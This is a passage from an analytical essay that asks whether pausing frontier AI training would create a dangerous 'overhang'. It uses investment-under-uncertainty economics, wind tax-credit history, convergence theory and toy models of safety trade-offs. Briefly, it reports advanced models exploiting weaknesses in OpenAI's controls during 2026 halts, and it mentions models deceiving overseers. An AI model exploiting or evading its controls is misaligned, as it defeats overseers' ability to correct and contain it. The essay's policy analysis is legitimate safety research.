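Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth 173 more. If the price rises, waiting costs the investor about 55, because they lose 200 in sales but save 145 by paying for the factory a year later. If the price falls, waiting saves them 400, because they don't build a factory that would have lost money. These two results average to a gain of 173.

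The gain from waiting does not depend on the size of the good outcome. If the price might rise to 3,000 instead of 300, waiting would still be worth 173 more than building now, because the investor would own the factory in the good case either way. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. For someone considering funding a giant AI data centre during a pause, the bad news would be that the government never lifts the restriction. The prospect of enormous profits if the restriction is lifted is not enough to make them build early.

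Waiting isn't always best. In the example, an investor should build now if the factory costs less than about 1,283. Pindyck adds that firms may be unable to wait if a rival could take a market with room for only one company, or if a patent or lease is about to run out. AI developers often believe they are in this kind of race, so they may prepare for the end of a pause even when ordinary firms would wait.

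The theory also explains less of the 43-fold growth than it may seem to. An investor who puts off building a factory that costs 1,600 has 1,600 to spend later, plus interest. If the last training run before a three-year pause cost $1 billion, spending would fully catch up only if the next one cost $43 billion. Revenue from existing models could supply some of that, but investors would not have seen the intermediate models that usually persuade them to pay for such an increase.

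### Drop, rebound and overshoot

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) simulates an economy in which many firms face choices like this at once. Firms in the model hire and invest only when business is clearly good, and cut back only when it is clearly bad. In between, they do nothing. When uncertainty rises, this middle range widens, so more firms do nothing. The initial effect is about as strong as raising interest rates by 7 percentage points and wages by 25%.

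In the simulation, output falls 1% to 2% below its trend after about three months, returns to it at around six months, and then gradually rises above it. US data from 1962 to 2008 show a similar pattern after events such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

The rebound and the overshoot have different causes. Output rebounds because firms catch up on the hiring and investment they had postponed, and only this part resembles investors holding money back until a pause ends. Output overshoots because the shock makes business conditions more variable when most firms are already close to hiring or investing. A small improvement is then enough to make a firm hire or invest, but a small decline doesn't make it cut back, so the added variability raises hiring and investment overall.

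Bloom also distinguishes uncertainty from bad news. When a shock permanently lowers demand or productivity, firms recover slowly because they no longer want everything they had planned to buy. Bloom treats the 2001 attacks as mainly a shock of uncertainty and the second oil crisis of the 1970s as mainly bad news. A pause would be both, because investors wouldn't know when it would end and couldn't earn anything from larger models in the meantime. The longer they expected it to last, the more it would act like bad news, and the less reason there would be to expect a quick rebound.

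A proposed rule can have this effect before it becomes law. In November 2001, US Federal Reserve officials noted that Congress's debate over tax incentives for equipment was a major source of uncertainty about investment. Bloom suggests that the debate may have held back the investment the incentives were meant to encourage. A long public debate about whether to pause AI could likewise delay some projects even if no pause followed.

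### Elections

Elections are a convenient test because firms know when most of the uncertainty will end. *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (Julio and Yook, 2012) found that firms invest 4.8% less in years with a national election, after allowing for growth opportunities and economic conditions. The data cover 48 countries from 1980 to 2005 (Calabria, 2011, *Political Uncertainty and Investment*). An earlier version of Julio and Yook's paper reports that firms also increase their cash holdings by 5.4% in the year before the vote, so they do save some of the money they hold back from investment.

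The pattern also appears in elections for US state governors. Jens found in *Political Uncertainty and Investment* that firms invest 5% less before these elections, and up to 15% less if they are especially sensitive to politics. They also put off selling shares and bonds to pay for new projects, so that money stays with outside investors, who can use it for something else. According to Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016), firms later make up most, but not all, of the lost investment.

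These effects are far too small to produce a dangerous jump. If firms held back 5% of a year's investment and added it all to the next year's, investment would rise by about a tenth, from 95% to 105% of normal. But firms would probably react more strongly to a pause than to an election, which seldom threatens to outlaw a company's main product.

### Wind farms and tax deadlines

American wind power reacted much more strongly to uncertain policy. In 1992 Congress created a tax credit for the electricity a wind farm generates in its first ten years, if the farm was running before the credit expired. Congress kept renewing the credit for short periods, often late. The US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012) counts three lapses between 1999 and 2004. Congress renewed the credit a few months after each lapse and backdated it to cover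 the gap. Developers hurried to finish before the deadlines and built little in the following year.

| Year | Position of the tax credit | New wind capacity (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Year after an expiry | 43 |
| 2001 | Expiring at the end of the year | about 1,700 |
| 2002 | Year after an expiry | 410 |
| 2003 | Expiring at the end of the year | about 1,700 |
| 2004 | Year after an expiry | 480 |
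| 2012 | Expiring at the end of the year | about 13,100 |
| 2013 | Year after an expiry | 1,087 |
| 2014 | Expired again, but farms already under construction qualified | 4,850 |

The figures up to 2004 come from EC&M's *Blowing It*, the 2012 figure from Berkeley Lab's *New Study Finds That the Price of Wind Energy in the United* (2013), and the last two from Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth*. In the 2012 rush, developers connected about 40% of the year's capacity in December alone, according to EIA's *Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December* (2013).

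New capacity in 2001 was about 40 times that of 2000, but this is weaker support for the overhang objection than it appears. Part of the jump reflects how little developers built in 2000, after rushing to finish projects before the 1999 deadline, and the next peak, in 2003, was no higher than the one in 2001. The biggest surge came in 2012, before the credit expired at the end of the year. Congress renewed it within days, but developers still built only 8% as much in 2013 as in 2012, because they had used up their nearly finished projects and had to start new ones. Investment returned within a year, and Breaking Energy's *Desperately Seeking Stability* (2014) reports that developers were building at a record pace by the end of 2013, but the capacity they completed in 2014 was still only 37% of the 2012 figure.

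The rush before each deadline suggests a different danger, which is that a pause announced in advance would first speed up AI development. If a government announced a cap on training compute a year ahead, developers would have good reason to do their largest training runs sooner. The pause would then begin with more powerful models than if the government had acted without warning.

Uncertainty about the credit also stopped wind developers from building by stalling their negotiations with the utilities that buy their electricity, according to Barradale (2010) in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*. The profitability of wind power had little to do with it. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents a unit to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. If both sides know the credit will continue, they can agree on 3 cents. If they know it has gone for good, they can agree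 on 5 cents, as long as the utility values the power that highly. If they don't know, the developer's lenders insist on 5 cents in case the credit disappears, and the utility refuses because the developer would pocket an extra 2 cents if Congress renewed it. Both sides therefore wait, even though they could have made a deal under either rule.

In a 2006 survey by Barradale, people in the wind industry expected the number of projects to fall by about two thirds if the production tax credit vanished permanently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* (2008) puts the actual falls after expiries at 76% to 93%. The comparison exaggerates the harm done by doubt, because developers had rushed to finish some of the next year's projects before each deadline. Still, an AI developer and a data-centre owner could similarly struggle to agree on a long lease during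 a pause if its value depended on whether the government would soon allow large training runs again.

Doubt about whether the tax credit would be renewed changed the timing of wind projects more than their number. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, estimates that in 2011 investors saw only about a 30% chance of renewal. If they had been certain of renewal, there would have been 52.7% fewer new projects that year and 24.1% more in an average year from 2012 to 2018. The total over the whole period would have been about the same, but the wind farms would have generated 8.7% more electricity because developers who built later could buy better turbines.

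This supports part of the overhang objection. Investors changed the timing of their projects by years without abandoning them, and those who built later got better equipment, as AI developers would get after a pause. But the credit's history made its return likely, and state rules required many utilities to buy renewable power. Investors in frontier AI would be less sure of having customers after a pause.

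The same rush happened again in 2026. S&P Global reported in June that a new law had given wind and solar developers 12 months, until 4 July, to start construction if they wanted four years to finish and keep their tax credits. Windtech International reported that firm orders for turbines in the first quarter were more than five times as high as a year earlier, but construction starts rose by only 8%. Investors can sign contracts much faster than builders can begin work, and the same delay would limit how quickly new money could become computing power after a pause.

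Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exporters paid ordinary American tariffs, but the United States reviewed this treatment every year and could have switched to much higher rates. That threat then ended, though the tariffs barely changed. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão concluded in 2017 that the end of the threat caused a substantial part of the later growth in Chinese exports, because more firms were willing to pay the upfront costs of entering the American market. The growth took years, although the threat had ended at once.

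### Leaving the field

In the AI Impacts post, Heninger expects a ban to drive money and people away. New technologies often make no profit at first, so they depend on enthusiasm about what they might do later. Investors and foreign governments would see a ban as a sign that the technology may not be the next big thing. Even if legislators call the ban temporary, people have reason to suspect that it will last. Heninger doubts that the enthusiasm would fully return afterwards, though he calls this part of his argument speculative.

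He expects venture capital to leave quickly and possibly return quickly. Skilled people respond more slowly, but if they expect a ban to last more than a few years, students choose other subjects and experienced staff look for other work. Winning them back takes longer than raising money. After a long ban, developers might therefore be able to buy more chips than they had the staff to use well, which would make the jump smaller.

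Heninger's argument applies less well to AI now than when he wrote it in 2023, because companies could support themselves with revenue from their existing models under a training-compute cap. Most researchers could also stay in the field, running smaller experiments or building products from existing models. A ban on all frontier research would be more likely to make them leave.

In an online debate about overhangs, one participant thought a pause would mean fewer people entering the field. Another replied that it would deter many people only if it lasted at least five years and people around the world expected it to continue. A third suggested that a cap could even attract money. While the cap held the leaders back, new companies could learn what the leaders already knew, and they would all be ready to compete when it ended. In that case, a pause would increase the number of developers able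 to use the overhang, regardless of how it affected the amount each could spend.

### What makes investors stay

The length of a halt matters because staying ready costs money. Suppose an investor has a site, a power connection and a team for a project that will be worth 600 when a halt ends. Keeping them together costs 100 a year, and the interest rate is again 10%. The table shows what staying ready is worth today under these invented figures. In the last column, the halt has an even chance of ending on time and otherwise never ends.

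| Length of halt | Certain to end on time | Even chance of ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 455 | 182 |
| 2 years | 322 | 74 |
| 3 years | 202 | −23 |
| 4 years | 93 | −112 |
| 5 years | −7 | −193 |

An investor who is sure of the end date should stay ready through a four-year halt but not a five-year one. If the chance of reopening is only 50%, three years is already too long. An investor who leaves can keep the money safe by lending it out or buying shares, and can bring it back later, but loses the prepared project and the team that knew how to run it. If they put the money into something they can't easily sell, such as a power station, they also lose the chance to return quickly.

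The calculation changes if the project can earn money during the pause. Under a cap on training compute, a data centre can still serve paying customers, so staying ready may cost nothing or even make a profit. Its owner can keep buying chips throughout the pause instead of choosing between waiting and leaving. The narrowest restrictions therefore keep the most capital ready for when the pause ends, and most of it would be working computers, not cash.

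A known end date also makes the jump larger. If a data centre takes two years to build and investors trust the date, they can start two years ahead and open it the day the pause ends. If they don't know when the pause will end, the bad news principle gives them a reason to hold off on anything that only large training runs would pay for. They would then start building after the pause, and the new capacity would arrive over several years. Pindyck advises governments that want more investment to offer stable and believable policies. A government that wanted less capital ready at the end of a pause would do better to tie the ending to safety conditions than to promise a date.

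If only one country pauses AI development, investors can move abroad instead of waiting or giving up on AI, much as Chinese developers rented chips in other countries. The country that paused would probably lose capital and staff to foreign competitors. It would then have less capital and fewer staff waiting to return to AI when the pause ended, but much of what it lost would already be speeding up AI development abroad.

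## How quickly an overhang can be used up

Developers who have chips, money and staff ready when a pause ends still need time to turn them into stronger models. If that took as long as ordinary progress would have taken, capabilities would not jump, however large the overhang. There has never been a long worldwide halt in AI training, so nobody has directly measured how long it would take. The closest evidence comes from economists who study how fast a country that has fallen behind can adopt existing technology.

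### The advantage of coming late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised late could borrow advanced technology instead of inventing it. He argued that those that succeeded grew faster than earlier industrialisers had, starting with a sudden spurt.

Latecomers also lacked things Britain already had, such as plentiful capital and skilled workers. Gerschenkron thought they could succeed by finding substitutes. Germany relied on large banks to supply capital, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state. In a review essay on the book, Fishlow (2003) objects that many countries never developed at all, and that such failures had no central place in the theory.

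Moses Abramovitz's *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) gives more attention to failure to catch up. Suppose a leading country and a follower each replace a 20-year-old machine with the best one now available. The leader's old machine was the best available when it was bought, so the new one brings 20 years of progress. The follower's was already 20 years out of date, so its replacement brings 40 years of progress. These gains shrink as the follower modernises, and its growth slows.

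Abramovitz added that a country can make the leap only if it has enough "social capability". This includes education, experience of running large firms, and financial markets that can fund them. The countries with the most potential are therefore "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it, which makes it easy to blame for any failure.

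Even a capable country may take a long time to catch up with better methods. Much of Europe had fallen behind American methods by 1913, but two world wars, the Depression and trade barriers kept it from catching up. Between 1938 and 1950, the average productivity gap between the United States and 15 other industrial countries grew by 39%. Then trade reopened, governments supported investment, and workers left farms for factories. The other countries grew very fast, but they still took about 25 years to use up the backlog of better methods.

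### The convergence equation

A simple equation describes this kind of catching up:

*g* = *g*₀ + λ × ln(*Y*₀/*Y*)

The follower's growth rate is *g* and the leader's is *g*₀. Their incomes per person are *Y* and *Y*₀, and the logarithm measures the gap between those incomes. The constant λ is the convergence rate, the share of the gap that closes each year.

*Convergence and Modernization Revisited* (Barro, 2012) discusses an "iron law" that λ, the rate at which a poorer country closes the gap between the logarithm of its income and the leader's, is about 2% a year. A country with a quarter of the leader's income would then grow about 2.8 percentage points faster than the leader at first, and more slowly as it caught up. Half of the gap would close in ln 2 ÷ λ years, or about 35 years, when the country would have half of the leader's income. Closing 90% of the gap would take about 115 years.

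The 2% rate holds only among similar economies, or after economists adjust for differences such as schooling and the quality of institutions. Barro warns that some poor countries might not converge at all unless these conditions improve. Abramovitz found that among 16 countries, the least productive in 1870 grew fastest over the next century, with a correlation of −0.97 between starting productivity and growth. But all 16 were rich by the end, and Abramovitz acknowledged that this biased the sample. When the economist Bradford De Long chose countries by their income in 1870 instead, the general tendency to converge disappeared.

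The wider record of poor countries catching up with rich ones is much less encouraging. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, cite an estimate that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. They find that poor countries fell behind by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, then caught up by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At that later rate, closing half the gap would take 99 years. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) reports that progress has since stalled in many developing economies, especially outside China and India.

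Most of these countries could read about better methods and buy better machines. An overhang of unused technology does not by itself produce fast growth.

### Recovery after a war

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy offered a theory of how a country can catch up without copying another. He argued that a country's output depends in the long run on the number and skills of its workers, but in the short run also on whether they have machines and workplaces. A war can destroy machines while most skills survive, leaving output far below what the workforce could produce. Investment then pays unusually well, and the economy grows fast until it returns to its earlier trend.

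In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), Vonyó tested this theory against its rivals and found that reconstruction explains most of the rapid growth of the main western industrial nations in the 1950s and 1960s. West Germany and Japan are the best-known cases. Abramovitz thought that western Europe and Japan clearly had the competence to use the best existing methods. A later study by Petros Milionis and Vonyó, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?* (2016), estimates that world growth from 1950 to 1975 would have been 40% lower without reconstruction.

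West Germany did not fit Jánossy's theory perfectly, because it had plenty of machines. According to a column on VoxEU, German industry's stock of buildings and equipment grew by 20% between 1936 and 1945 despite the bombing. In late 1948, 44% of West German industrial machinery stood idle. Bombing had destroyed so much city housing that millions of people were stuck in the countryside, far from the factories where they were needed. Price controls and import limits also held industry back.

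West German industry had a real hardware overhang after the war, but it did not produce an instant jump. Vonyó (2014), in *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder*, found that the industry took a decade to close its postwar productivity gap. Growth was rapid by historical standards throughout, but firms could use their machines only as fast as they could bring workers to them.

Eastern Europe had a worse shortage of people, because killings, expulsions and flight left many factories without their owners or anyone who knew how to run them. The VoxEU column attributes much of the region's slower growth to this shortage and to low investment, rather than to communism alone.

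Most economies do not recover from disaster as West Germany did. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that 29% of economies regain their pre-war output per person within five years, bne IntelliNews (2023) reports. In *Recovery from economic disasters*, Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2024) found that output losses across large collections of economic crises averaged more than 26% in the first few years and were remarkably persistent. The catch-up model of a pause assumes that progress returns to its old trend, but output in these economies often does not.

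### Nobody to copy

While Gerschenkron's latecomers were not industrializing, other countries invented and tested new methods, and the latecomers could then copy the ones that had worked. The comparison fits an AI company that pauses alone, or a country whose developers pause while foreign developers continue.

After a worldwide halt, no developer would be ahead, so developers would have no stronger model to copy and nobody to hire who had trained one. They could exploit only the inputs that kept growing during the halt, such as chips and methods that researchers had tested in small runs. The gap in the convergence equation would be the distance to a frontier that nobody had reached, and developers would have to discover much of what a latecomer could borrow from a leader.

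Jánossy's theory fits a worldwide halt better because it doesn't depend on there being a leader. In his theory, one input falls behind the others, and output rebounds when that input recovers. But Jánossy thought the scarce input was machinery, which a firm can buy. After a training-compute cap, developers would have plenty of machinery but little experience of very large training runs, which they could gain only by doing them. They would be more like West German factories in 1948, which had idle machines.

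The economic growth rates don't carry over to AI. Countries need decades partly because they have to educate people and move them out of farming, whereas AI companies can start a training run with the staff they have. Suppose a pause leaves a 100x compute overhang. If developers halve the remaining gap, measured in orders of magnitude, every three months, they gain 75x from the overhang in the first year. If halving the gap takes three years, they gain 2.6x in the first year, which is less than the 5.2x by which frontier training compute already grows annually. If it takes 35 years, as is typical for countries, they gain about 9%.

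### Steps that take calendar time

Some parts of AI development take months or years no matter how much money a company has. The table's chip and training figures come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and its data centre figure is the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier. The last two columns show which steps developers would still have to take after two kinds of halt.

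| Step | Time needed | After a training-compute cap | After a halt that also stops chip and data-centre construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a chip factory | Years | Mostly done during the cap | Still to do |
| Make a stock of new chips | Many months | Mostly done during the cap | Still to do |
| Build a one-gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Mostly done during the cap | Still to do |
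| Train a new frontier model | About 3 months | Still to do | Still to do |
| Fine-tune a trained model | Much less than 3 months | Still to do | Still to do |
| Learn from a middle-sized run before a larger one | No good measurement | Still to do | Still to do |

A cap on training compute leaves developers free to finish the slowest steps, such as building data centres, before the cap ends. They might still need some time afterwards to reassign chips, because many would be busy serving customers. A company that moved chips into training would lose revenue and might break contracts, but moving them would take far less time than building a new data centre.

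The three-month figure for training also depends on developers having enough chips. If a company wants a training run 100 times larger but has only 10 times as much computing power, the run takes 30 months instead of three. The company would probably choose a smaller run that it could start at once and finish sooner.

Developers could skip middle-sized runs, but problems that are harmless in a small run can ruin a large one, and a failed run wastes months. The table below shows how the size of the step between runs affects the time needed to use up a 100x overhang. It assumes that every run takes three months and that developers study each model for another three months before training the next. The three months of study is an invented figure, because nobody has measured how long developers need to learn from a middle-sized run.

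| Increase in compute at each step | Runs needed | Time until the 100x run is finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100x | 1 | 3 months |
| 10x | 2 | 9 months |
| 4.6x | 3 | 15 months |
| 3.2x | 4 | 21 months |

If training compute instead grew at its current rate of 5.2x a year, it would take about 34 months to grow 100x. Even cautious developers who made the same increase in four steps would finish sooner than that, unless they spent more than seven months studying each model.

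### How far behind followers run

The time followers take to match frontier models is another clue. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

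These lags show that a follower can reach a known level of performance within a year of the leader, but not that it could do so as quickly if it weren't already training its own models while the leader trains the next one. The lags are also small compared with the overhangs that critics of a pause have in mind. At the current growth rate of frontier effective compute, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 to 4, which is far less than a factor of 100.

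Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier, advancing at roughly the same pace, rather than steadily catching up as they would if the convergence equation applied in its simplest form. Likely reasons are that their developers have less compute and must wait before they can study a new frontier model. Countries with weaker institutions can similarly settle into a position below the leader.

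### Is there a minimum time?

An essay written in August 2023 argues that using up an overhang takes a minimum amount of time because some steps have to follow others. Developers might therefore need nearly as long to work through parts of an overhang after a pause as they would have needed without the pause. The author also expects a pause to reduce demand for almost every input to AI progress. The forum commenter's estimate of a 32,000-fold jump, discussed earlier, was a reply to this essay.

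The essay then examines how much time a jump would take away. Many opponents of a pause care most about the period just before AI becomes far more capable than people, and many of them already expect it to last only a couple of years. If developers would take 24 months to get through that period without a pause, and at least 18 months after one, the overhang would shorten it by at most six months. The loss would be much larger only if developers could use up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year, which the author doubts.

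This framing is useful because it lets readers compare two lengths of time instead of estimating the size of the overhang. It also works well against a critic who expects a fast takeoff anyway. Someone who expects a ten-year takeoff has more time to lose, but the author finds such a slow takeoff implausible.

The argument is much stronger for a broad halt than for a cap on training compute, because years of building would remain when a broad halt ended. One critic accepted that little except hardware would improve during a thorough halt on AI research, but thought a cap on the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

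After such a cap, developers could technically use up the overhang in about the time of one training run. The longer times in the second table depend on developers choosing smaller steps, and a company that fears its rivals may not wait. If the climb would have taken 24 months without a pause, a single three-month run would shorten it by 21 months, while four careful steps would shorten it by three. The essay's argument therefore holds only if developers have a reason to be patient, a rule requires them to be, or large jumps usually fail. Nobody has tested jumps of this size at the frontier.

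### Whether AI-run research would shorten it

AI systems could reduce the minimum time by doing much of the research themselves. Forethought lists delays in training and chipmaking as a reason to think that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would not be extremely sudden. But it says these delays might shrink as the systems find faster ways of working.

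By one estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute would make an AI-driven takeoff 25 times as fast. Critics reply that more compute can't speed up every step. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, they can run many more experiments at once, but they can't use this week's results until next week. Computer scientists describe a similar limit with Amdahl's law:

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

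*S* is the overall speed-up, *p* is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a year of progress consists of nine months of research and three months of waiting for a training run. If AI systems do the research 25 times as fast, it takes 11 days instead of nine months, but the whole year's progress still takes 3.4 months, an overall speed-up of about 3.6x. Even if the research were instant, the three-month wait would limit the speed-up to 4x.

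That limit holds only while the training run takes three months. If AI researchers found a method that needed half as much compute, the same chips could finish the run in half the time, and the overall speed-up would rise to about 6.5x. They could also fine-tune existing models, which is much quicker than training new ones. Forethought suggests that progress could in theory get fast enough to double effective training compute about once a day. However, it gives only about even odds that AI-run software research would keep accelerating by itself, even without regulation or other human bottlenecks.

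How soon AI systems could speed up progress after a pause depends on when the pause begins. If governments cap training before AI can do most research, developers will first have to train at least one stronger model at the pace of human researchers. If governments impose the cap when AI can almost replace those researchers, the accumulated chips could run a very large number of AI assistants on the first day after the cap ends. AI assistants could even prepare the next training run while the cap is still in force. The minimum time needed to use up the overhang is therefore likely to be shortest after a pause that starts late, when the next models to be trained may also be the most dangerous.

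## Whether a later, faster climb is more dangerous

Even if developers used up an overhang within months of a pause ending, the pause could still have made people safer. Whether it did depends on what developers learned during the pause and what they would have learned from a slower climb. Critics of pausing think the last years before AI becomes dangerous are far more useful for safety than earlier ones. If so, a pause trades some of the most useful years for less useful ones.

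### Why the last years might be worth most

Belrose argued that engineers need feedback because they rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt. They have to see what it does wrong, choose a fix and check that the fix works. During a pause, researchers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators want) could do this only with models up to the strongest already trained. In 2023 that was GPT-4, which Belrose thought researchers could already align fairly well. If a burst of progress followed the pause, they would have too little time to study each new model before a stronger one arrived. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such bursts.

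Two other writers tried to give the strongest case for why Altman prefers early AGI with a slow takeoff, though neither fully accepted it. They conceded that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. Their argument for hurrying was that delay makes a slow takeoff less likely, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

They valued that time so highly for several reasons. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and use each generation of models to help align the next. Legislators tend to respond to things that have already happened, and then need time to draft and pass rules. The public learns to cope with AI by living with it, so people who had used only weak systems would be badly prepared for the sudden arrival of strong ones.

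The writers also expected companies to agree on a slow takeoff more easily while there were only a few leading developers, all of them Western. Chinese developers have since come within months of the frontier, so much of that advantage has gone.

### What people could do with a pause

The August 2023 essay that questioned how fast developers could use up an overhang also argued that the most direct benefit of a pause is delay. If dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, it arrives later, however sharp the jump afterwards. A five-year pause therefore has a large benefit if dangerous AI is expected in two years, and a much smaller one if it is expected in 20. According to the essay, the overhang is a side effect, and critics have to show that it outweighs the benefit of delay.

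Carlsmith similarly argues that if developers at some stage need more time to make the next generation of AI safe, and don't take it, they will fail. In his view, anyone who admits that developers might need that time but rejects all restraint is planning to die if they do. He accepts that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the progress it has built up, but he lists this as one of several possible drawbacks and doesn't estimate how large the harm would be.

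He would use the time mainly for alignment research, most of it done by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Researchers could do this only if the rules let them run capable models on plenty of chips, so a ban on nearly all AI work would prevent it. Belrose feared that milder rules could have a similar effect, because officials might insist on approving each safety project in case it also made AI more capable.

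Some people want to use a pause to raise human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects this approach to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains, so a three-year pause would end long before it produced results.

### A small model of the trade

This model is only an illustration. Suppose four steps separate today's AI from dangerous AI, and developers normally take a year over each. Governments impose a three-year pause at the start, and developers then take *c* years to climb the four steps. (Earlier, *c* stood for the share of lost growth.) Let *w* be the value of a pause year for safety, measured in frontier years. A frontier year is a year of safety work done while models advance at the normal pace.

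Without the pause, people get four frontier years before dangerous AI arrives. With it, they get *c* years of climbing plus three pause years worth *w* each. The pause therefore helps only if

*c* + 3*w* > 4

| After the pause | *c* | Dangerous AI arrives | *w* must be above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full catch-up | 1 | Year 4 | 1 |
| Two thirds of lost progress recovered | 2 | Year 5 | 2/3 |
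| One third recovered | 3 | Year 6 | 1/3 |
| No catch-up | 4 | Year 7 | 0 |

In each row, *w* has to exceed the share of lost progress that developers recover for the pause to help. One commenter on the case for early AGI guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later. On that guess the share is one half, so the pause helps if a month now is worth more than half as much as a month near the end.

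Under full catch-up, a pause year has to be worth more than a frontier year. That seems to decide the question in the critics' favor, but the table assumes everybody knows the danger starts at step four. The danger could start earlier, in which case the pause would delay it too. The next table keeps full catch-up and varies the step at which AI becomes dangerous.

| Danger starts at | Arrives without a pause | Arrives with a pause | *w* must be above |
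| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Year 1 | Year 3 | 1/3 |
| Step 2 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 2/3 |
| Step 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 | 1 |
| Step 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 | 1 |

If all four are equally likely, people get 2.5 frontier years on average without a pause and 3*w* + 0.25 with one. So the pause helps if *w* is above 0.75, even though developers catch up completely.

Critics can reply that frontier years aren't equally valuable. Suppose the four years are worth 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 2, and the danger does start at step four. If developers jump over the first three steps, people lose 2 frontier years' worth of work, and *w* has to be above two thirds. If the pause starts a year later and developers jump over the last three steps, people lose 3.6, and *w* has to be above 1.2. So someone who thinks the last year is the most valuable needn't oppose an early pause, because the jump may end before that year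 begins. People lose more with a late pause, but each year of the pause may also be worth more, since researchers have stronger models to study.

The model treats every year of climbing as equally useful, however fast developers go. This overstates the case for a pause if developers take all four steps in a single rushed year, because a legislature that needs a year to pass a law would be three AI models behind by the end. If the rushed year is half as useful as a frontier year, *w* has to be above about 1.2 instead of 1.

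A longer pause helps in one way, because people can lose at most the original four frontier years. After a ten-year pause, even a three-month climb leaves them better off if *w* averages more than 0.375. But *w* would probably fall over time, because researchers do the easiest work first. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research.

### What a pause year is worth

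Nobody has measured *w*. Belrose tried to judge it from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few small experiments. MIRI, then the leader in theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose expected that a pause would bring back those conditions, and that plausible but false ideas would become accepted because nobody could test them. If Belrose is right, *w* is close to zero.

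The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had almost nothing to study, whereas researchers in a pause would have every model trained so far. Some of the small experiments also turned out well. One of the successes Belrose cites is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that it worked on Atari games and simulated robots. The method didn't need a frontier model, but developers found out how useful it was for language models only when they had large ones to try it on.

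The more recent evidence from OpenAI's two halts in 2026 is also mixed. The company learned about weaknesses in its controls because advanced models exploited them, which supports Belrose. But after the second failure, it did much of the repair work while training was stopped. Engineers who have just discovered a serious fault may get more done in a month without new models than in a month with them. For a short halt after such a discovery, *w* could be above 1.

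The value of a year's pause also depends on the kind of work done during it. Researchers can't observe how a much stronger model would deceive its overseers until somebody trains one, but governments can write laws, train inspectors and learn to track chips before then. A pause would therefore help more with unprepared institutions than with failures that appear only in stronger models.

Belrose's argument is weaker now in one respect. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, while a pause now would leave them with models that can do a good deal of research themselves. Under a training-compute cap, the chips that pile up could also run more copies of those models on safety work. They would then raise *w* during the pause as well as shorten *c* after it.

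### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied a closely related question, which is how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that if a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of appearing each year. Each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe:

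d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the probability that there will be a disaster, and *λ* is the rate at which one would appear. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%.

In the example, half of the industries that adopt the new technology can't go back to the old one after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's normal output. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because the output lost to a short delay is small compared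 with future output.

This model is a problem for the overhang objection. Its technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, so a gap opens between what people use and what they could use, yet it is still best to hold back. But the planner in the model releases the technology one industry at a time and keeps control throughout, so the restraint never ends suddenly. The result also depends on people learning about the danger simply because time passes.

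*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. (Gans is a different person from Gan, whose pause models came up earlier.) Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

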